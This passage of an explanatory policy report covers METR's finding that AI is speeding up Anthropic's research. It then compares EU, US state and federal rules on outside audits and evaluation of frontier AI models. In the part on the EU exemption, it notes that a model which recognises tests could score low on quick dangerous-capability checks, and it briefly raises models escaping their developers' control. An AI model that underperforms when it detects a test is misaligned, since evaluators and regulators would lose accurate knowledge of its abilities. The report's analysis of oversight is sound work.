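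The episode also shows how hard it is to apply a precise threshold to imprecise measurements. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is not meaningful when the confidence interval around METR's later estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8. A company that waits for proof that it has reached 2 could go well past it first. It would be safer to act once the company has plausibly crossed the threshold, especially if the threshold is meant to give early warning.

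Crossing it would not necessarily stop Anthropic, which in February had weakened its pledge to pause development. The November findings also support METR's objection from May that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

### Anthropic's reply and the critics

McCandlish, the officer responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and that development could accelerate further by default, though he found it hard to say how large the current speedup was. He promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood under its policy, along with new safety and security measures.

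His agreement with METR makes the main finding more credible in one way, because Anthropic knows what is in the redacted pages and did not dispute the result. But a company about to sell shares has little reason to deny that it is improving its products twice as fast. Investors may see the finding as good news, much as they saw METR's chart of time horizons.

Brinsa objected that the public received METR's verdict without the evidence for it. Others drew much stronger conclusions from the report than METR had. Mowshowitz wrote that, by naive extrapolation, AI systems that could fully improve themselves were less than a year away, though he acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or that obstacles could appear. Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's own data on how much of its research Claude leads, and thought the company's research could plausibly be almost fully automated by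 the end of 2027. METR's study offers only limited support for such dates, because one year of faster progress on well-specified tasks cannot show when AI systems will be able to choose their own research directions. METR's other tests suggest that judgement is still one of these systems' weaknesses.

The finding was awkward for Amodei, who had called for a slower pace in the middle of METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic. Much of the work on the models METR examined must have happened before his essay, and he had asked the whole industry to slow down together, so the finding does not show that he broke his word. But METR now has a baseline, and if its embedded team repeats the measurement in 2027, it could tell the public whether Anthropic has slowed down.

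## What laws and government agreements ask of outside evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily admitted outside evaluators in the autumn of 2026, and either could end the arrangement. By December 2026, few laws required outside scrutiny. Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers, but those audits do not begin until 2028. In the European Union, companies that sign a code of practice commit to outside evaluation, with two exemptions. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act only require companies to disclose what outside help they used. The White House Accord of September 2026 is a voluntary promise, and the FRONTIER Act, the most demanding of these texts, is a bill in Congress.

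### Europe's rules for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning risk of serious harm to public health, safety, rights or society as a whole. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to pose this risk unless the company can show otherwise. The threshold in the American laws is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations.

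Article 55 requires these companies to evaluate their models with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make the models misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The article does not require an outsider to do any of this. One of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose but create no duties, mentions "internal or independent external testing", so a company could lawfully choose internal testing.

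The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show they meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs accepts more than the Act requires. The code's safety and security chapter commits signatories to appoint qualified independent evaluators and to run their own tests. Evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and enough security to protect what they learn. The chapter gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most tests. OpenAI has signed the code, yet it gave SecureBio four days with GPT-6 Astra. This did not necessarily break the code, because the 20 days are only an example.

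A company can do without outside evaluators in two cases:

- The new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through a full assessment. The company has to show that the new model brings no new ways of causing harm and scores no higher on quick tests of dangerous abilities.
- The company cannot find a qualified evaluator despite reasonable efforts, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

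The exemption for similar models is sensible for small updates, since repeating a full evaluation every few weeks would waste the time of scarce evaluators. But the company itself judges whether the models are similar, and a model that recognises tests could score low on the quick tests used for the comparison. The exemption for companies that fail to find an evaluator is easier to abuse. A company could insist on a right to veto publication, receive no applications, and truthfully report that it had looked for an evaluator and found none. The regulator would need to check the terms on offer as well as the number of applicants.

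Signatories also commit to giving outside evaluators free access, after release, to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards and the models' written reasoning. They send the regulator a report on each model, with any outside evaluators' reports or a justification for having none. They publish at most a summary, and only if doing so would help assess or reduce systemic risk.

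Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. A company that has not signed must still comply with Article 55, but it can try to persuade the regulator that its own tests are enough.

### The AI Office's powers and its contractors

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply.

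The AI Office can demand documents, and if these are not enough to establish compliance, it can evaluate the model itself. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. The company must then provide access, which can include the source code. If the AI Office finds a serious problem, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

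Under Article 92, the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf. It already pays contractors for technical work, including METR, which works on methods of assessing loss of control, and SecureBio, which has a share in a contract for biological evaluations. If the Commission used such contractors to test a model, they would for the first time have access that a company could not lawfully refuse.

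This could also leave one evaluator working with both the regulator and the company under investigation. If the AI Office investigated an Anthropic model with METR's help, Anthropic might worry about what METR's embedded team had passed on, and the AI Office might worry that METR wanted to keep its place inside the company. The simplest solution would be to use a different evaluator, if another has the same expertise.

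### Disclosure in California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) on 29 September 2025, and the law has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

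SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A company that used none could probably comply by saying so.

New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to resemble California's SB 53, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that neither New York nor California requires annual third-party audits.

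Such disclosure is still useful because readers can see which companies avoid outside testing, and a company that lies about it risks a penalty. But neither law assigns anyone outside the company to check whether what it publishes is true.

### California's laws on the auditors themselves

Newsom signed two further laws on 9 September 2026, both about AI auditors. SB 813 creates a class of "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risk. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require any developer to hire one. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

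California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors will apply and what will disqualify them. Auditors can lose their designation for reasons that include conflicts of interest, misleading reports and poor cybersecurity. They may charge a reasonable market rate to the company they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the result. Their operations and management must be independent of the company. Each auditor will report every year on its methods and funding. The law does not require anyone to publish what an auditor found at a particular company.

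An earlier, more ambitious version of the California bill included a new state safety commission and an "advanced safety standard" against which auditors could assess AI systems, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted version gives the work to an existing agency and has no such standard.

AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, anyone who sells or conducts the kinds of AI audit the law covers must be registered, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors must also avoid financial, business or employment ties that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

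Legislators weakened one of these rules during drafting. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law bars them only from seeking or accepting one while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could write a favourable report and apply for a job at the company as soon as the audit ends.

California will have a register of auditors but will not require the largest developers to use them. Illinois does require those developers to be audited, and California's register could help them find an auditor. But California's criteria for expert auditors are due on the day Illinois's audit requirement begins, and the register will follow a year later.

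### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Act's definitions and thresholds closely follow those of California and New York, so the audits will apply to the same few companies.

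Illinois's SB0315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. According to LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315* (2026), a developer's framework must cover third-party evaluations and the risks from using models internally, and the law sets rules for the auditor's access and for keeping and publishing the results.

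Developers will also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). An auditor could start by comparing these reports with the company's own logs, since failing to report a critical incident found in the logs would be a clear breach.

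Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, a company does not "deploy" a model by giving it to a third party mainly for evaluation. The company can therefore let evaluators examine an unreleased model without first publishing what the law requires for a new release.

An Illinois audit will assess whether a company complied with its own framework, so the quality of that framework matters a great deal. If the company promised little, the auditor can find full compliance without learning much about the danger its AI poses.

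### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and Trump described the approach as "self-policing". The accord relied on the companies more than his June order, in which he told the government to set up a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release.

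The companies that signed the White House accord promised four layers of control: monitoring their models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors to receive the reports. Under the wording in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the outsider assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a weak filter would pass if it worked as the company designed it.

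The accord leaves the companies to develop standards at regular meetings and, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, does not name a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. It also does not guarantee outside evaluators any particular access or require companies to publish the evaluators' findings. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, but it would struggle to prove that a company had broken a promise this general.

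The accord's main value may be political. All six companies have publicly agreed that outside assessment is "critical to ensuring a safe future" and that it may make sense to turn these steps into law, which will make it harder for them to argue later that audits are unworkable. A federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October was due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027.

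### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action by early September. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two kinds of outside check.

Large developers would need an annual audit of whether they had followed their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. The requirement would apply to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million over three years. The auditor would get timely access to staff, systems and unredacted records, but the company could require the auditor to work on its premises and limit note-taking. The company could pay the auditor, but the payment could not depend on the result,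 and neither could have a financial interest in the other. It is unclear whether the rule on financial interests would exclude a firm such as Accenture, which has a large joint business with Anthropic.

Very large developers, with $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue over three years, would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the company's framework and safeguards were good enough. It could examine models that only the company's staff use, including any like the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

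Under the bill's unusual definition, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits worth $200 billion and has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 3%, the expected damage is $300 billion and the model fails. Nobody can currently tell a 1% chance of such a catastrophe from a 3% chance. The verifier would be giving an opinion on the question that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the science is not ready to answer. A company with optimistic forecasts of its own usefulness could also justify a great deal of risk.

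The verifier would send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit it first. The company would then have 14 days to explain how it would respond to any recommendations, and the verifier would have seven more days to judge whether that response was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy, with reasons for the redactions. Federal or state officials who thought the company had removed too much could ask the Commerce Department to check the redactions. METR had no way to get such a check when Anthropic cut most of the evidence from its study.

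The bill would require a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days, followed by renewable periods of 90 days, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Defying a suspension order could cost $10 million a day, and other breaches up to $1 million a day. If the danger were serious but not imminent, the company would have to respond to the verifier's recommendations, but the bill does not expressly require it to carry them out.

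The FRONTIER Act would also override state laws on the same subjects, including those of California, New York and Illinois. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a draft that circulated in June would have restricted state laws on AI model development more generally, for three years.

| | EU code of practice | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
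| Status | AI Act enforceable since August 2026 | SB 53 in force; RAISE from January 2027 | In force from January 2027; audits from 2028 | Bill introduced in July 2026 |
| Who is covered | Signatories with models above 10²⁵ operations | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Much the same developers as in California | Large and very large developers, by spending and revenue |
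| Outside assessor | Qualified evaluator, unless exempt | None required | Independent auditor | Independent auditor, plus a licensed verifier for very large developers |
| What the assessor judges | How dangerous the model is | Nothing | Compliance | Compliance; for very large developers, also whether safeguards are adequate |
| Access | Versions with few safeguards; written reasoning | No duty | Set by the law | Staff, systems and unredacted records |
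| Who chooses and pays | Company appoints; access after release is free | Not applicable | Company hires | Company hires; the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result |
| What the public sees | A summary, in some cases | The company's framework and model reports | Audit results, under the law's rules | Summary and redacted report |
| Failure to comply | Fines; restriction or withdrawal of the model | Civil penalties | Civil penalties | Daily penalties; suspension if catastrophe is imminent |

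### One company under three sets of rules

Suppose a developer with $8 billion in annual revenue sells its models in Europe, California and Illinois. In its framework, the developer promises to use 50 written questions to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, before anyone uses it. In 2028 the developer builds four models. It tests three and forgets the fourth, which only its own researchers use. It then prepares to release one of the tested models.

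In Europe, where the developer has signed the code of practice, it looks for an outside evaluator before the release. The evaluator gives the model laboratory-planning software and several weeks of difficult tasks, and finds that the model can help with steps the 50 questions did not cover. The developer has to include this finding in its report to the AI Office and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If the AI Office disagrees, it can investigate and restrict the model. But the evaluator may never learn of the fourth model, because the European duties apply to models that a company puts on the market.

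In California, the developer publishes its framework and the result of its 50 questions, and discloses whether outsiders took part, but outsiders don't have to do anything. The developer could hire one of the state's recognised auditors, but it would choose what the auditor examined.

The Illinois auditor compares the framework with the company's records. It finds four models but only three test results, so it reports that the company broke its promise. It has no duty to design a better test, so it could find the 50 questions fully compliant no matter how easy they were.

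Europe's evaluator therefore checks whether a company's tests are strong enough, while Illinois's auditor checks whether the tests were done. A company selling in both places would face both checks, unless it qualified for a European exemption. The FRONTIER Act would combine them in one law.

### Who lobbied for these rules

Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, sponsored SB 813, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. In California, a bill's sponsor is the outside group that proposes and promotes it. Fathom does not sell audits, so it has less to gain than an auditor, but two of the texts closely match the model it has spent years promoting.

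Fathom (2026) welcomed the FRONTIER Act as the most complete federal plan so far. It argues that legislators cannot write technical rules fast enough, whereas competing verifiers can keep improving their methods and can lose their licences if their work fails. King makes a similar case in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, on behalf of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The one important change Fathom wants would fill the bill's largest gap by letting the government make companies fix known weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

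AI companies have mostly supported rules they find acceptable. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before the bill passed, and it was already publishing its own safety framework at the time. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's audit requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI would benefit from one federal law replacing three state laws. But the bill would also give a verifier far more access than OpenAI has given Apollo, so OpenAI's support is not merely a way to avoid scrutiny.

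Others in the industry warned that the "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. At a hearing on AB 1405 summarised by Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because there were no objective standards for judging auditors. The Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits with the audited accounts that businesses already rely on.

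Evaluators have also argued for outside scrutiny. Apollo asked governments for certification, and METR and Apollo staff co-wrote AVERI's paper, which argued for it as well.

### Why make audits compulsory

A company with something to hide is the least likely to invite an investigator, so voluntary scrutiny is weakest where it is most needed. Companies that do cooperate still tend to set the terms. OpenAI, for example, chose which dates its Hugging Face investigators could cover and excluded its own safeguards from the investigation. A law that guaranteed investigators access and time would make those terms non-negotiable.

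Someone also needs to check the disclosures that laws require. In August 2026 Anthropic's public account of how much AI was speeding up its research was more reassuring than its private one, and METR discovered this only because it could read both. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a wider shift from companies' own documentation towards verification.

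Compulsory audits could also reduce the competitive disadvantage of being cautious. A company that delays a release for outside testing may lose customers to one that does not. If every large developer has to admit auditors, none gains an advantage by refusing. This benefit depends on how demanding the audit is, because a company that does more than the law requires would still be at a disadvantage.

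### Captured auditors and scarce ones

Critics of compulsory audits worry that auditors will become too friendly with the companies that hire them. All the American texts let the developer choose its auditor, so a company could look for the most lenient one. The ban on fees that depend on the result does little to prevent this.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could revoke a verifier's licence if it lost its independence, or if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately safeguarded. A verifier that had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy would keep its licence, which gives verifiers a good reason to report weaknesses. The government could also order an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings. But the department would need skilled staff to supervise the verifiers, and its existing testing centre has struggled to keep a director. An independent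 body that assigned auditors would be a stronger protection, but none of the American texts creates one.

Strict independence rules would make qualified auditors even scarcer. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to demonstrate their independence from the AI industry. If officials read that requirement strictly, it could rule out two of the most experienced evaluators, because Apollo receives fees from AI companies and METR receives free use of their AI.

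Each text deals with this shortage differently. The European code excuses a company that cannot find an evaluator. The FRONTIER Act would delay compulsory verification until a year after the government had licensed a verifier able to take on a client, and would have Congress's auditors report annually on whether there were enough verifiers. Illinois instead sets a fixed date, which assures new auditors of future customers and so gives them a reason to train staff now. It also risks a rush of superficial audits in 2028. That risk seems acceptable for compliance checks, which people experienced in other kinds of audit could learn to do, but it would be much harder to accept for judgements about whether a model could cause a catastrophe.

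### Legal protection without real scrutiny

A company that has passed an audit may use it as a defence when something goes wrong. The first version of SB 813 would have given certified developers a formal defence against some lawsuits. Under the enacted version, an audit that meets the state's standards counts as relevant evidence in a case about harm but does not decide the case. This is a reasonable compromise because a developer can show that it took care, and a victim can reply that the audit was shallow or that the developer ignored its findings.

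The FRONTIER Act would instead protect the verifiers. If a model caused a catastrophe, victims could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of "willful misconduct", not just carelessness. The bill takes its definition of misconduct from a federal law that protects companies supplying vaccines and medicines in public health emergencies.

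There is a serious argument for giving verifiers some protection from liability, because a small non-profit could not pay for a disaster costing more than $1 billion or insure itself against one. Without protection, the only organisations willing to verify frontier models might be those with little to lose. But the bill's immunity goes further than this argument requires. A negligent verifier would mostly answer to the agency that licensed it, although Fathom wants verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". Capping liability at a fixed sum would leave verifiers insurable and still give them a reason to be careful.

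### Cost, and the companies that escape

Audits take a larger share of revenue from smaller companies, but the thresholds exempt most start-ups, and the burden on the rest looks modest. AVERI's paper estimates that an audit at its second assurance level costs at least $1 million. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue at which a company becomes a large developer in California. The share could be higher under the FRONTIER Act. A developer that had just passed that law's threshold of $50 million over three years would earn about $17 million a year, and the same audit would take 6% of that. But the developer would also have spent at least $1 billion on AI, so it should be able to afford the audit.

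A bigger problem with the thresholds is that they depend partly on sales. A laboratory could spend $5 billion training an extremely capable model, sell almost nothing, and need no outside audit under Illinois's law or the FRONTIER Act. The European rules depend on computing power instead, but they would not apply until the laboratory offered the model in Europe. A model that is not for sale could still escape its developers' control or help an employee make a weapon. Legislators could fix this by requiring an audit of any developer whose spending or use of computing power exceeds a certain amount, whatever it earns.
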